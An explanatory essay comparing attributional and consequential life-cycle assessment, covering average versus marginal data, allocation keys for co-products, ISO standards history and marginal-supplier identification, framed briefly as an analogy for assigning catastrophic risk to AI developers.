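# Attributional and consequential life-cycle assessment as rival accounting philosophies, and what they teach about charging AI developers for risk

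## What life-cycle assessment measures, and how two versions of it arose

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) is a method for estimating a product's environmental burden over its whole life, from extracting raw materials through manufacture and use to disposal. Companies, consultants, researchers and public authorities have used it widely since about 1990 to compare products, find the dirtiest step in a supply chain, and support environmental labels and policies. A carbon footprint is essentially an LCA that counts only greenhouse gases.

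The method has two main versions, which can give very different figures for the same product. Attributional assessment gives each product a share of existing burdens. Consequential assessment estimates how a decision changes total burdens. Much of the dispute between them is technical, but the underlying problem is how to charge one party for a harm that many produce together. The same problem arises in AI governance, where a regulator might charge a developer for all the catastrophic risk its systems pose, or only for the risk that would not exist without that developer.

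### From functional unit to impact

An assessment starts from a functional unit, the quantity of service for which the analyst calculates burdens. *Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Schaubroeck et al., 2021) gives the example of 1,500 lumens of white light for 100 hours. The unit is light rather than a bulb because a bulb that lasts ten years and one that lasts a year can be compared only by the light they give. To compare a car with a bus, *Functional unit and reference flow*, a teaching page from the French engineering university UTC, proposes moving one person 10 kilometres as the unit.

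The analyst next compiles the inventory, listing the processes that deliver the functional unit (mining, refining, manufacturing, transport, use, waste treatment) and working out how they connect. *Central concepts in LCA*, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, calls the connected whole the "product system" and its smallest part a "unit process". For each unit process, the analyst records what goes in and what comes out, and scales the figures to the functional unit. The final inventory table lists only what crosses the boundary between the economy and nature, such as crude oil going in and carbon dioxide coming out. Steel that passes from the mill to the car plant stays inside the system, so it isn't listed.

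The impact calculation then turns these flows into effects. It converts kilograms of carbon dioxide into a contribution to global warming, and that warming into damage to human health, ecosystems or natural resources, the three things LCA is conventionally meant to protect. The international standards call these impacts "potential" because the calculation adds up emissions from different places and years, its models are uncertain, and some of the effects lie in the future.

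### Average and marginal data

Nearly every inventory includes electricity, and much of the argument over method has been about how to model it. Suppose a grid delivers 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. Dams supply 80 million of them with almost no emissions, and gas plants supply the other 20 million at 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The grid average is therefore 80 grams per kilowatt-hour. If a bakery installs another oven and draws one more kilowatt-hour, a gas plant has to supply it, because the dams already use all the water they get from the year's rain. Emissions rise by 400 grams. For that kilowatt-hour, an analyst who uses average data will record 80 grams and one who uses marginal data will record 400, and both will have calculated correctly.

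The gas plant is the marginal supplier, meaning the producer whose output changes when demand changes. This holds whoever physically supplies the buyer, so the gas plant would respond even if the bakery stood next door to a dam. The marginal figure can also be lower than the average, as on a coal-heavy grid where investors meet new demand by building wind farms.

Ekvall (2020), in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, explains the difference with a curve. Let B(Q) be the total burden of a production system when its output is Q. Then:

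- average data equal B(Q)/Q;
- marginal data equal the slope of the curve at today's output, over a range short enough to treat the curve as a straight line;
- incremental data, for changes too large for that, equal [B(Q + ΔQ) − B(Q)]/ΔQ.

A study of a future fleet of electric cars would need incremental data, and its result per kilowatt-hour would often depend on the size of the fleet. If the decision-maker can shut down the entire system, then ΔQ = −Q, and the incremental figure equals the average, B(Q)/Q, assuming that a closed system has no burden. Most decisions are far smaller than that, so the choice between average and incremental data matters a great deal in practice.

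Average data require no guess about who will respond, but they do require a decision about where the system ends. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment*, a 2003 report by the Danish LCA researcher Bo Weidema, cites a calculation for Switzerland, which trades a great deal of electricity with its neighbours. The result was 21 grams of carbon dioxide for Swiss production alone, 140 for production plus imports minus exports, and 500 for the average of the continental network to which Switzerland belongs. The Swiss analysts recommended a fourth figure, 48 grams, which leaves out power that only passes through the country. Marginal data instead require someone to work out which plant responds, and the methods for doing so rest on heavy assumptions.

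### Processes that make several products

A second difficulty arises when one process serves several life cycles at once. A refinery makes many fuels, and a steel mill may sell its waste heat. A combined heat-and-power plant uses the same fuel to produce both electricity and hot water for district heating, so anyone assessing the heat has to decide how much of the plant's emissions to assign to it.

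Suppose the plant emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Allocation divides the 100 tonnes between heat and electricity by some key, such as energy content or price. If the key gives the heat 60 per cent, the heat is assigned 60 tonnes. Under substitution, if demand for heat keeps the plant running, the analyst assigns all 100 tonnes to the heat and then subtracts the emissions that the plant's electricity avoids elsewhere. If that electricity displaces gas power that would have emitted 70 tonnes, the heat is assigned 30. If it displaces coal power that would have emitted 120 tonnes, the heat is assigned minus 20. The negative figure would make no sense as a share of the plant's emissions, but it is an estimate of a change, and in the coal case total emissions fall when the plant runs.

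Changing how a by-product is used can also affect emissions far outside the supply chain. Brander (2021), in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of*, describes Scottish whisky distilleries that began to burn their grain residues in place of fossil fuel. Their reported emissions fell, but livestock farmers who had been feeding the residues to their animals had to buy more soy meal, which adds to soy cultivation and so to deforestation abroad. Brander gives no tonnages, so the case shows how the effect arises but not how large it is. Whether burning the residues raises or lowers total emissions also depends on what would otherwise have happened to them. When a reader pointed out that some might have rotted and released methane, Brander agreed that burning those would avoid emissions.

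### How one method became two

Analysts saw almost from the start that different LCAs could contradict each other. Ekvall, who has worked in the field for more than three decades, reports that they still do, despite many attempts to harmonise, standardise and regulate the method. As the examples above show, two competent people could assess the same product and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was better than its rival, because they chose different electricity data and treated the by-products differently. In the early 1990s researchers began to suggest that these were two types of study, rather than good and bad versions of the same one.

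Weidema added the market half of that idea in 1993, when he argued that an inventory should reflect the market consequences of choosing a product. The usual practice was to follow materials and energy backwards from one supplier to the next. But when a supplier cannot expand, another producer will meet any extra demand, and Weidema held that this producer belongs in the inventory. His 2003 report for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency makes it a fundamental rule that the data must reflect, as far as possible, the processes that a decision actually affects.

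A Dutch project that ran at the same time did not accept the rule and recommended that analysts deliberately ignore market mechanisms. According to Weidema, who is not a neutral source on this dispute, the reasoning was apparently that nobody can model markets in full and that a partial model may add large uncertainties. The two teams agreed on many basic concepts but could not agree on the recommendations, though they tried.

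"Attributional" and "consequential" became the standard pair of terms at a three-day workshop on electricity data in October 2001, attended by about 40 people, including experts in power generation and in LCA. *The International Workshop on Electricity Data for Life Cycle Inventories* (2005) lists marginal versus average data as the first topic and the division of burdens among co-products as another. "Attributional" had been used before, and Weidema cites works from 1997 and 1998 for it. Earlier writers had also spoken of "retrospective" and "prospective" studies, but those labels mislead, because an attributional study can estimate a product's share of next year's burdens, and a consequential study can examine the effects of a decision made in 1990.

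The names came with clear definitions. An attributional study estimates what share of the world's environmental burdens belongs to a product, while a consequential study estimates how a decision changes those burdens.

### The 2011 definitions

People used the same names for the two versions but defined them differently, and rival definitions multiplied over the following decade. *Global Guidance Principles for LCA Databases* (2011) was the closest thing to an agreed text. It was published by the Life Cycle Initiative, a joint programme of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Society of Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry (SETAC). It came out of a week-long meeting in Shonan Village, Japan, in February 2011, where the ground rules required the 48 participants from 23 countries to speak as individuals and not for their employers.

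*Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* (Weidema, 2018) reproduces definitions of the two approaches. In the attributional approach, the analyst assigns inputs and outputs to the functional unit by linking or partitioning unit processes "according to a normative rule". Somebody has to choose that rule, and a different choice would give a different share. In the consequential approach, the analyst includes activities "to the extent that they are expected to change" when demand for the functional unit changes. The result therefore depends on a forecast, which can be wrong.

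The two approaches can differ even in which processes they count. Schaubroeck and colleagues give the example of someone buying a car that is already in the showroom. An attributional study of the car includes its manufacture. A consequential study of the purchase excludes it, because a decision cannot cause something that happened earlier, but includes any further cars that the industry builds in response to the sale. A consequential study can also assess other decisions, such as stopping an activity or dumping waste in a forest.

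Schaubroeck and colleagues compared the competing definitions and settled on the UNEP/SETAC pair, mainly because it has the broadest international backing, which they acknowledge is an argument from convention. Ekvall prefers slightly different wording, which contrasts describing the flows to and from a life cycle with describing how flows will change. Other researchers doubt that two categories are enough, because published studies often mix elements of both. That describes practice fairly, but researchers who mix the two questions in one study may answer neither.

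Guinée, Cucurachi and colleagues (2018), in *Digesting the alphabet soup of LCA*, list six more types of LCA, among them "anticipatory", "prospective" and "scenario-based", and argue that every type except the attributional explores some changed situation. They regard the contest between schools as a dead end because nobody can check most LCA results against reality. That is a good reason to be modest about any particular number, but the schools still answer different questions. They themselves distinguish the life-cycle impact of a kilowatt-hour from the French grid in 2006 from the effect of deciding to buy an additional kilowatt-hour.

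### The silence of the ISO standards

The main international reference for LCA is a pair of 2006 standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO 14040 and ISO 14044. An annex to ISO 14040 describes two approaches without naming them. One assigns flows and impacts to a product system, typically as an account of the product's history, and the other studies the consequences of possible future changes.

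Because of this omission, an analyst can do either kind of assessment and claim to have followed the standard. *Definition of Product System and Solving Multifunctionality in ISO 14040–14044* (2022) points out that the main text of ISO 14040 defines a product system as a model of the product's life cycle, which fits attributional assessment, while the annex calls for the processes that a decision affects, which fits consequential assessment. These can be different sets of processes, as the showroom car illustrates.

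ISO came close to fixing this inconsistency. By January 2018, drafting groups had prepared text that would have added the UNEP/SETAC definitions to ISO 14044 and required every study to state which approach it used. Weidema, who published the draft as a historical record, reports that a committee meeting in Berlin that year halted the work. Amendments in 2020 left the inconsistency in place and explicitly introduced substitution without specifying which kind of study it suits. The position appears unchanged since. Portail Qualité's *Life Cycle Assessment* (2026), an August data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, still lists the 2006 editions with their 2017 and 2020 amendments. The only LCA standard it shows in preparation covers a different subject, chain-of-custody models.

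### "Attributional" or "allocational"

The vocabulary is also still in dispute. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which trains specialists in emissions accounting, now writes "allocational" where most of the LCA literature writes "attributional". Gillenwater (2023), in *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?*, explains that to attribute something often means to name its cause, as when people attribute their success to hard work. The new term avoids suggesting that an inventory identifies causes, when it only divides a total among companies or countries.

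The complaint has some force. *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting* (Gillenwater, 2025) uses the verb "attributes" in describing the consequential method, the one that does try to identify causes. Weidema, however, had favoured "attributional" over "retrospective" because of the word's legal sense, the attribution of guilt, blame or responsibility, which he thought described what such studies were doing.

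## The attributional case for charging each product a share of the total

Defenders of attributional assessment see it as a kind of bookkeeping. Tillman's *Significance of decision-making for LCA methodology* (2000) contrasts this accounting perspective with one that investigates the consequences of alternative actions. A company's accountants record what it spent last year and divide the total among departments, without estimating what it would have spent under a different chief executive. An attributional analyst divides existing burdens among products in much the same way.

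Brander and Wylie (2011), in *The use of substitution in attributional life cycle assessment*, turn this into the principle that an assessment should count only burdens that physically occur and never subtract avoided ones. They argue that countries and companies keep inventories of actual emissions, and a product figure that includes a credit doesn't fit into such an inventory. They found an example in the British government's 2011 guidelines for company reporting. The factors for recycled waste included a credit for the virgin material that recycling displaces, while the other emission factors represented actual emissions, so a company that followed the guidelines would have added two different kinds of number together.

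Actual burdens are also easier to check than forecasts. An auditor can compare a power plant's reported emissions with its fuel bills, and its reported output with its meters. The auditor can also confirm that the analyst correctly applied the stated rule for dividing those emissions among products, but no measurement could show that the rule itself was wrong.

Heijungs and Guinée (2007), in *Allocation and ‘what-if’ scenarios in life cycle assessment of waste management systems*, looked at plants that treat many kinds of waste at once and also deliver energy and recovered materials. Most analysts dealt with the extra products by substitution, which took so many "what-if" assumptions that studies of the same topic reached quite different results. Heijungs and Guinée concede that partitioning (allocation by a key) also involves arbitrary choices. Probably the best defence of it, though a modest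 one, is that an analyst who partitions does not claim to know what would have happened otherwise.

Ekvall also argues that more detail brings an attributional result closer to a definite answer, at least once the analyst has set the rules, while one more causal link in a consequential study can reverse the result.

Not every life-cycle assessment (LCA) is meant to inform a decision. Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022), in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*, point out that people also use LCA to learn about a product, or to find out which stage of its life, or which item in a household's consumption, contributes most to environmental impact. Product declarations and environmental labels are other common uses. Some researchers regard labelling as a typical attributional task, while others reply that a label exists to influence purchases and should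 therefore report consequences. Finnveden and colleagues do not settle this dispute, but they reject the assumption, which they find behind much of the criticism of attributional LCA, that consequences are the only proper basis for a choice.

Proponents of attributional assessment disagree among themselves. Finnveden and colleagues, a group that includes both Heijungs and Guinée, would allow substitution in attributional studies, probably with average data for the displaced product. Brander and Wylie would not, because the avoided emissions never happened, even if they are estimated with average data. Finnveden and colleagues also deny that the results for all products must sum to the world's total.

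### From processes to burdens

Heijungs, Yang and Park (2022), in *A or I-A?*, illustrate the calculation with an imaginary economy of two processes, one that makes electricity and one that makes fuel. The table gives the flows for one run of each, with a minus sign for anything the process uses up.

| Flow | Electricity production | Fuel production |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | −2 litres | 100 litres |
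| Electricity | 10 kWh | 0 |
| Carbon dioxide | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Sulphur dioxide | 0.1 kg | 2 kg |
| Crude oil | 0 | −50 litres |

The calculation uses five symbols:

- **A** is the technology matrix, the block of numbers in the top two rows. It records what the processes supply to and take from each other.
- **B** is the environmental matrix, the block in the bottom three rows. It records what each process emits to nature or extracts from it.
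- **f** is the final demand, meaning the products that must leave the system to deliver the functional unit. Here that is 0 litres of fuel and 1,000 kWh of electricity.
- **s** is the list of scaling factors, which give the number of times each process has to run.
- **g** is the inventory, the list of total burdens that the analyst wants.

The processes together must produce exactly what the functional unit requires, with nothing missing and nothing left over. In symbols, As = f. For the two processes this means:

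- fuel: −2s₁ + 100s₂ = 0
- electricity: 10s₁ + 0s₂ = 1,000

The electricity line gives s₁ = 100, so the power plant runs 100 times and burns 200 litres of fuel. The fuel line then gives s₂ = 2. For systems with thousands of processes, software solves the equations by computing s = A⁻¹f, where A⁻¹ is the inverse of A, the matrix that undoes multiplication by A.

The burdens follow from g = Bs. Carbon dioxide comes to 1 × 100 + 10 × 2 = 120 kg and sulphur dioxide to 0.1 × 100 + 2 × 2 = 14 kg. The crude oil entry is −100, which means that 100 litres are extracted.

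Practitioners also use these sums to find which stages contribute most to each burden, which they call hotspot or contribution analysis. The power plant emits 100 of the 120 kg of carbon dioxide, and fuel production emits the other 20 kg, or about 17%. Fuel production accounts for a larger share of the sulphur dioxide, at 4 of 14 kg, or about 29%. It therefore deserves more attention from someone trying to reduce acid rain than from someone trying to reduce carbon emissions.

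The method assumes that each process's inputs and emissions scale in proportion to its output. It also needs a matrix A that is square and invertible, which in practice usually means one process for each product. A process with two products breaks this pattern. If the power plant also sells its heat, A gains a row for heat but no new column. The equations then have no solution for a customer who wants 1,000 kWh of electricity and no heat, because the hundred runs that generate the electricity also produce heat.

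Allocation repairs the matrix by replacing the plant with two imaginary plants, one for electricity and one for heat, and giving each a share of the fuel and the emissions. Schaubroeck and colleagues object that neither half is realistic, since a unit that burns biogas to deliver heat and power will always deliver both. They are right, but this counts against partitioning only if someone thinks the halves describe machinery rather than divide an account. Heijungs and Frischknecht (1998), in *A Special View on the Nature of the Allocation Problem*, already listed allocation among the important unsolved problems in inventory analysis.

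Schaubroeck and colleagues show that conventional LCA software solves the same linear system for attributional and consequential studies. A study is attributional when the analyst fills A and B with average data and partitioned processes.

Those numbers are fairly easy to find. According to Ekvall, most databases contain averages and few contain marginal data. Analysts can also fill gaps with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Finnveden and colleagues regard these tables as inherently accounting tools, and therefore well suited to attributional work. The tables cover a whole national economy, so they include distant suppliers that a process-by-process inventory often leaves out, but they combine many different products into broad groups.

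### The average of what?

An analyst who uses average data must choose which producers to average over, and Ekvall describes the options. When a component's supplier is known, good practice is to use that supplier's own figures, if possible for the individual processes in the plant. Often the supplier is unknown, perhaps because nobody has made the product yet or because the buyer keeps switching suppliers. The analyst then averages over the area where the buyer shops or the area the market covers, which may be the whole world.

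Electricity is harder because nobody can trace power through a grid from one plant to one socket. Analysts follow the contract instead. If it names a producer, they average over that producer's plants on the network. If it specifies wind power, they average over the producer's wind farms, or use a single site if the contract names one.

Without such a contract the analyst has to draw a line on the map, and Ekvall describes several ways to do it in northern Europe:

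- The nation is the traditional choice, and many influential guidelines still recommend it, with regional grids for very large countries. One can defend it on the ground that national authorities regulate the sector, but local authorities and the European Union affect it too.
- The market is an alternative. Traders on the Nordic exchange, Nord Pool, long made it natural to speak of a Nordic system. As the exchange and the cables have grown, a North European boundary has become more reasonable, and a European one may follow.
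- Transmission limits give smaller areas. Northern and southern Sweden often have different prices because the lines between them can't carry enough power.
- The synchronised grid is the area within which power flows without conversion to direct current. This boundary runs through the middle of Denmark. Jutland belongs with continental Europe, and Zealand with the rest of Scandinavia.

After setting the area's boundary, the analyst must still decide whether to average over the electricity produced there or the electricity used there. Averaging over use requires adjusting for imports and exports.

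In the Swiss calculation described earlier, these choices made the largest average more than twenty times the smallest. The analyst no longer has to guess about markets but has to adopt a convention about borders instead. A manufacturer in a country with plenty of hydropower will prefer the national border.

### Dividing the emissions of a heat-and-power plant

Suppose a plant burns gas, emits 180 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and delivers 300 MWh of electricity and 500 MWh of heat. One way to divide the emissions is by energy content. Heat makes up 500 of the 800 MWh, or 62.5 per cent, so it gets 112.5 tonnes and electricity gets the other 67.5.

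But a megawatt-hour of electricity is worth more than a megawatt-hour of hot water. If electricity sells for €60 per MWh and heat for €30, the plant earns €18,000 from electricity and €15,000 from heat. Heat brings in 45.5 per cent of the revenue, so allocating by revenue assigns it 81.8 tonnes.

Ekvall lists a third possible key, exergy, the amount of work a quantity of energy could do. Electricity can turn almost entirely into work, while lukewarm water can do very little. If a fifth of this plant's heat could become work, the heat would count as 100 MWh against 300 for electricity and be assigned 45 tonnes.

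| Key | Electricity carries | Heat carries | Per MWh of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy content | 67.5 t | 112.5 t | 225 kg |
| Price | 98.2 t | 81.8 t | 164 kg |
| Exergy | 135 t | 45 t | 90 kg |

Each row adds up to 180 tonnes because the keys only divide emissions between the two products. (Substitution would not preserve the total.) Suppose a homeowner could instead install a boiler that emits 200 kg per MWh of heat. The district heating is dirtier than the boiler if emissions are allocated by energy content but cleaner if they are allocated by price, even though the plant and its fuel are the same.

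Shares based on price also change when prices do. If the price of electricity doubles to €120, heat's share falls to 52.9 tonnes, although the plant burns the same amount of gas. Ekvall recommends averaging prices over several years to dampen these swings. A physical key is steadier, but the products often don't have one in common. A refinery's products can all be compared by mass, energy content, exergy or price, but a steel mill's steel and waste heat can be compared only by price. In many studies, price is the only key an analyst can use consistently through the whole life cycle.

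No allocation key can get everything right. Schaubroeck and colleagues give the example of a sawmill that makes planks and sawdust. If the analyst divides the incoming timber between them by price, the sawdust may be assigned more or less carbon than it physically contains.

### How much the choice of key matters

The main objection to the attributional position is that if the allocation key is a convention, and a different convention reverses the study's result, then that result depends on the analyst's choice as much as on the product.

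In Brander and Wylie's example, a plant turns wheat into ethanol and, for each tonne of ethanol, 1.03 tonnes of a dried grain residue that farmers use as animal feed. The process emits greenhouse gases equivalent to 2.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of ethanol. An analyst who divides these emissions by the products' price assigns 1.62 tonnes to the ethanol, compared with 1.29 by energy content and 1.07 by mass, and assigns the rest to the feed. A producer who switched from price to mass would cut the fuel's reported footprint by a third without changing anything at the plant.

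There is some evidence on the other side. In *Calculating the Influence of Alternative Allocation Scenarios in Fossil Fuel Chains*, Guinée and Heijungs (2006) tested how different allocation keys affect the footprint of driving an average Dutch diesel car for one kilometre. In their data, from the large Swiss LCA database ecoinvent, the car's product system contained 54 processes with more than one product. They picked the seven that contributed most and recalculated the footprint with prices, with physical keys and with the database's default settings.

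Dividing burdens by price instead of by a physical measure could make a very large difference for individual processes. South African platinum production also yields nickel and copper, and platinum carried 65.8 per cent of the burdens by price but 0.3 per cent by mass. At the refinery, diesel carried 13.9 per cent by price and 9.6 per cent by the physical measure. But the totals for the car differed only by a factor of between 1 and 1.5.

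Guinée and Heijungs call that modest, and it is compared with the platinum figures. But a factor of 1.5 also separates the highest and lowest figures for wheat ethanol, and it is easily enough to reverse a comparison between two similar products. The car was also a favourable test case, because none of the seven processes contributed more than 5 per cent to any of its environmental impacts except the depletion of natural resources, so changing the keys could have little effect on the others. Guinée and Heijungs describe the exercise as a quick scan and say that no general rule links the size of the allocation factors to the size of the final result. The key seems to matter less when the shared process is far back in the supply chain, and more when the product under study is itself a co-product, as district heating and ethanol are.

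One reply is that some allocation keys are better than others because they reflect why a process exists. Guinée and Heijungs reject mass for this reason in the platinum case, where price works much better. In Russia, where the ore yields the same metals in different proportions, allocation by price assigns 46.9 per cent of the burden to nickel and 10.7 per cent to platinum. Ekvall argues more generally that investors usually build and run a plant because they expect a profit, and that a product's revenue roughly measures its contribution to that profit. Dividing by price therefore divides the burdens according to the reasons for causing them. The argument fails for municipal sewage works and landfills, which nobody runs for profit.

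Even where the argument works, it justifies less than it may appear to, because price helps to explain why a plant runs but not what difference one customer's purchase makes. In the example above, heat brings in 45.5 per cent of the plant's revenue, but emissions wouldn't necessarily fall by 45.5 per cent if every heat customer left. The plant might close, or it might carry on generating electricity and throw the heat away.

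Another reply is to try several keys and report all the results, as ISO 14044 recommends when more than one procedure seems applicable. This works well when the heat-and-power plant is compared with a boiler that emits 250 kg per MWh, because district heating is cleaner under every key in the table. When the boiler emits 200 kg per MWh, which option is cleaner depends on the key. Such a sensitivity test is much less useful to someone who must print one number on a label or charge one amount of tax.

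### What the rules settle

People who need one number usually turn to an agreed rulebook. When every company in an industry has to use the same allocation key and electricity boundary, none can pick the ones that make its product look best. These choices are still conventions, but individual analysts no longer make them.

The general standard, ISO 14044, does not go this far. As Schaubroeck and colleagues describe it, analysts should split a multi-product process into separate processes if they can, then try system expansion, and only then partition, preferably by a physical property. For the heat-and-power plant, this order still allows several answers. Analysts cannot split the process, because one fire makes both products. System expansion originally meant widening the functional unit, in this case to 300 MWh of electricity and 500 MWh of heat together. That gives 180 tonnes without any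 key, but it does not help someone who buys only heat. Since the 2020 amendment, system expansion can also mean substitution, which gives a different number. Partitioning by energy content gives the heat 112.5 tonnes. Schaubroeck and colleagues advise against following this order of preference, partly because they think nobody can show one key to be superior to the rest.

More specific rulebooks exist, but *Archetypes of Goal and Scope Definitions for Consistent Allocation in LCA* (2020) reports that their recommendations diverge and that every allocation procedure seems to be compatible with ISO 14044. Many of the rulebooks recommend substitution for co-products and recycling, and several offer partitioning as an alternative. For recycled materials, they often suggest a cut-off, under which the material carries no burden from its earlier life into its new one. Brander and Wylie found a contradiction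 within a single set of standards, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which many companies use for their emissions reports. Its 2011 product standard permitted substitution, while its company standard called for actual emissions only.

Environmental product declarations, which are footprints published under a common programme, have the tightest rules. Ekvall says that their guidelines specify the method in detail, and he gives this as one reason why attributional results depend less on who does the study. A declaration may therefore be comparable with another from the same programme, but not with an ordinary study that only follows ISO 14044. There is more agreement on electricity. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's 2011 product standard, the 2017 instructions of the International EPD System (which runs one such declaration programme) and the European Commission's 2018 guidance on product footprints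 all recommend national averages, or regional ones in very large countries, when the supplier is unknown.

Fixed rules protect the calculation against manipulation, but the result can still be misused. Ekvall gives the example of Norway and Sweden, where the average electricity is very clean because little of it comes from fossil fuels. An attributional study there can conclude that energy efficiency hardly matters for electric appliances. It can also favour heat pumps over district heating from a gas-fired heat-and-power plant, and perhaps even from one that burns biofuel. These results may be correct as statements about each product's share of existing burdens. Ekvall thinks that a consequential study would be unlikely to produce them, and a government that treated them as advice on what to build could well increase emissions.

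## The consequential case for charging each decision the change it causes

If attributional results can lead a government to raise emissions when it means to cut them, perhaps analysts should estimate the effects of decisions instead. In 1998, the Danish LCA researcher Henrik Wenzel held that the only purpose of an LCA is to inform decisions, as Brander, Burrit and Christ (2019) recount in *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*. On that premise, the only suitable method is one that aims to capture everything a decision changes.

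In his 2003 report for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, Weidema reaches a similar position by looking at how people use attributional results. A company that has found the dirtiest stage of its product's life cycle will want to improve it. To learn what each possible improvement would change, the company needs a consequential study, so Weidema thinks it might as well have begun with one. He extends the argument to product declarations, because shoppers use them to choose between products.

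Weidema applies the same reasoning to the question of how much car driving contributes to the world's environmental burdens, which seems to be purely about the present. Steelworks, roads and refineries serve many activities besides driving, so the answer depends on how much of them someone decides to attribute to driving. He concludes that the question has an objective answer only if it means "what would the world look like now without cars?" But that version also requires choices, because a world without cars might have more trains or more compact cities, and its emissions would depend on which.

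Weidema also directs the usual complaint about uncertainty at attributional studies. He writes that analysts can estimate and control the uncertainty of a consequential study, while the error in an attributional one is "fundamentally unknowable and uncontrollable". He is right about anyone who uses an attributional figure to predict the effect of a decision, because nobody can tell how far off the prediction is without also doing the consequential study. The criticism does not apply to an analyst who only reports a share under a stated rule and predicts nothing.

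A further argument concerns incentives. Suppose an old factory has both dirty and clean production lines, while a newcomer has only clean ones. Average data make the old factory look worse, but in a growing market both would meet new orders by installing the same modern equipment, so a consequential study gives them the same result. Critics worry that the old factory then has no reason to clean up its dirty lines. Weidema replies that averages give it little reason either, because its owner can split the business and sell the clean lines' output to environmentally minded customers and the rest to everyone else, without changing total emissions. A consequential study could instead credit the factory for a binding promise to upgrade its old lines as sales grow. That reply seems fair, though someone would have to check that the factory kept its promise.

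### Finding the marginal supplier

An analyst who judges a decision by what it changes has to know which producers respond to it. *Marginal production technologies for life cycle inventories* (Weidema, Frees and Nielsen, 1999) proposed a five-step procedure for identifying these producers. The 2003 report for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency extended the procedure to large changes and added default assumptions for analysts who lack market information.

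1. Decide how large and how lasting the change is. A change counts as small if it leaves the market's trend, constraints and production costs as they were, and its effects are then proportional to its size. Most changes are small in this sense. Weidema cites a calculation in which an extra billion kilowatt-hours of demand affects the same power technologies as one extra kilowatt-hour. By default, the analyst assumes that the change affects investment as well as the use of existing plants, because individual purchases add up to the trend that investors watch.

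2. Identify the market. Ekvall and others once assumed that extra Swedish demand for aluminium would expand production in Europe. A critic pointed out that aluminium trades worldwide, so the extra capacity could be on another continent, running on that region's electricity. The analyst can stop at this step if one supplier's output really does follow one customer's demand, as when local farms supply straw to a power plant. A factory's own generator qualifies only if it produces less when the factory uses less. If it would keep running with the factory closed, the analyst should treat the factory's electricity as coming from the general market.

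3. Find the trend. When demand is growing, or falling more slowly than equipment wears out, somebody will install new capacity, and a purchase affects how much. When demand is falling faster than that, a purchase affects how soon an old plant closes. European demand for ammonia was falling when Weidema wrote, mainly because of political limits on nitrogen fertiliser. A modern plant in western Europe used 29 gigajoules of energy per tonne, and an old one in eastern Europe used 48. A farmer who bought fertiliser made with the modern plant's ammonia did not cause anyone to build another such plant. The purchase helped to keep an old one open, so the assessment should use the figure of 48.

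4. Exclude suppliers that can't respond. Regulation may cap their output, or they may lack raw materials. Some goods are by-products whose volume depends on demand for something else. Much protein feed for livestock is a by-product of the food industry, for example, so extra demand for feed protein leads to more soybeans.

5. Choose among the remaining suppliers by cost. If the market needs new capacity, the analyst picks the technology that is cheapest to expand, and if plants are closing, the one that is most expensive to run. The relevant costs are those that count with the people who make the investment, so a pollution cost that private investors ignore doesn't belong in the calculation.

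Sometimes no supplier is left after the fourth step. European Union quotas fixed the total volume of milk at the time, so buying a litre did not increase production but left less milk for the least profitable use, typically milk powder. A consequential assessment of that litre would therefore leave out the farm, and Weidema expected consumers to wonder, "Why is the cow not part of the life cycle?" Buying organic milk, however, led over time to more organic and less conventional milk within the same quota, so the assessment should count the difference between the two kinds of farming.

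A companion guideline from the Danish EPA notes that the producer the procedure identifies may have no dealings with the buyer. It adds that marketing staff usually have the necessary market information, and that collecting it takes much less work than collecting environmental data. Consequential studies can also be smaller than attributional ones, because the analyst leaves out every process that does not change. Ekvall agrees that they can be smaller but still expects them to cost more, since they often need data on additional processes and markets.

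Weidema and colleagues describe data on marginal technologies as more precise and more stable over time than averages, but Ekvall calls the uncertainty about marginal effects in an energy system extremely large. The two claims are compatible because an engineer can describe a new gas-fired plant very precisely even though nobody can be sure that the extra demand will lead to one being built.

### One purchase and a whole power plant

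A household's lighting can be charged for new power-plant capacity even though it will almost certainly not cause anyone to build a plant. Ekvall justifies this with expected values. Suppose a new plant would deliver a billion kilowatt-hours a year, and a household's new lamps use an extra 1,000. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that this extra demand leads an investor to build the plant, the expected increase in capacity is one millionth of a billion, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which equals the increase in consumption.

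This argument assumes that investors build to meet demand, which isn't always true. Ekvall wrote in 2020 that a change in Swedish electricity use might not affect new investment, because northern Europe had spare capacity and companies were building wind and solar farms for political and strategic reasons. Even so, higher demand could delay the closure of a coal or nuclear plant.

The five-step procedure also simplifies by assuming that some suppliers adjust fully to the change in demand while all the others do not respond at all. Ekvall adds that it treats each market as separate from its neighbours, considers either short-term or long-term effects although most changes have both, and assumes that only economic reasoning drives decisions. He describes it as a structured way to arrive at an assumption about marginal effects, rather than a method of identifying the actual ones. That seems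 right, but with a structured assumption, unlike an unstructured guess, a critic can see which step went wrong, as happened with aluminium.

### When the response is spread across a market

Economists would usually expect extra demand to raise the price a little, so that producers make somewhat more and other buyers make do with somewhat less. How much of each happens depends on two elasticities. Let *s* be the percentage by which producers raise output when the price goes up by 1 per cent, and *d* the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. For a small increase in demand:

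- the share that comes from new production is *s*/(*s* + *d*);
- the share that comes from other buyers' reduced consumption is *d*/(*s* + *d*).

If *s* is 1 and *d* is 0.5, two-thirds of the extra demand leads to new production, and other buyers give up the remaining third. The five-step procedure normally treats *s* as so large that all the extra demand leads to new production. At the opposite extreme, milk under a quota has an *s* of zero, so every extra litre comes from another buyer.

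A partial equilibrium model does this calculation for one market or a few linked ones, while holding the rest of the economy constant. A general equilibrium model covers all the markets in an economy, including those for labour and capital, so it can follow a change further, for instance from a fuel subsidy to crop prices, then to farm incomes, and then to what farmers buy. General equilibrium models need many more elasticities, which researchers have to estimate from past behaviour, and they usually combine many different products into broad sectors.

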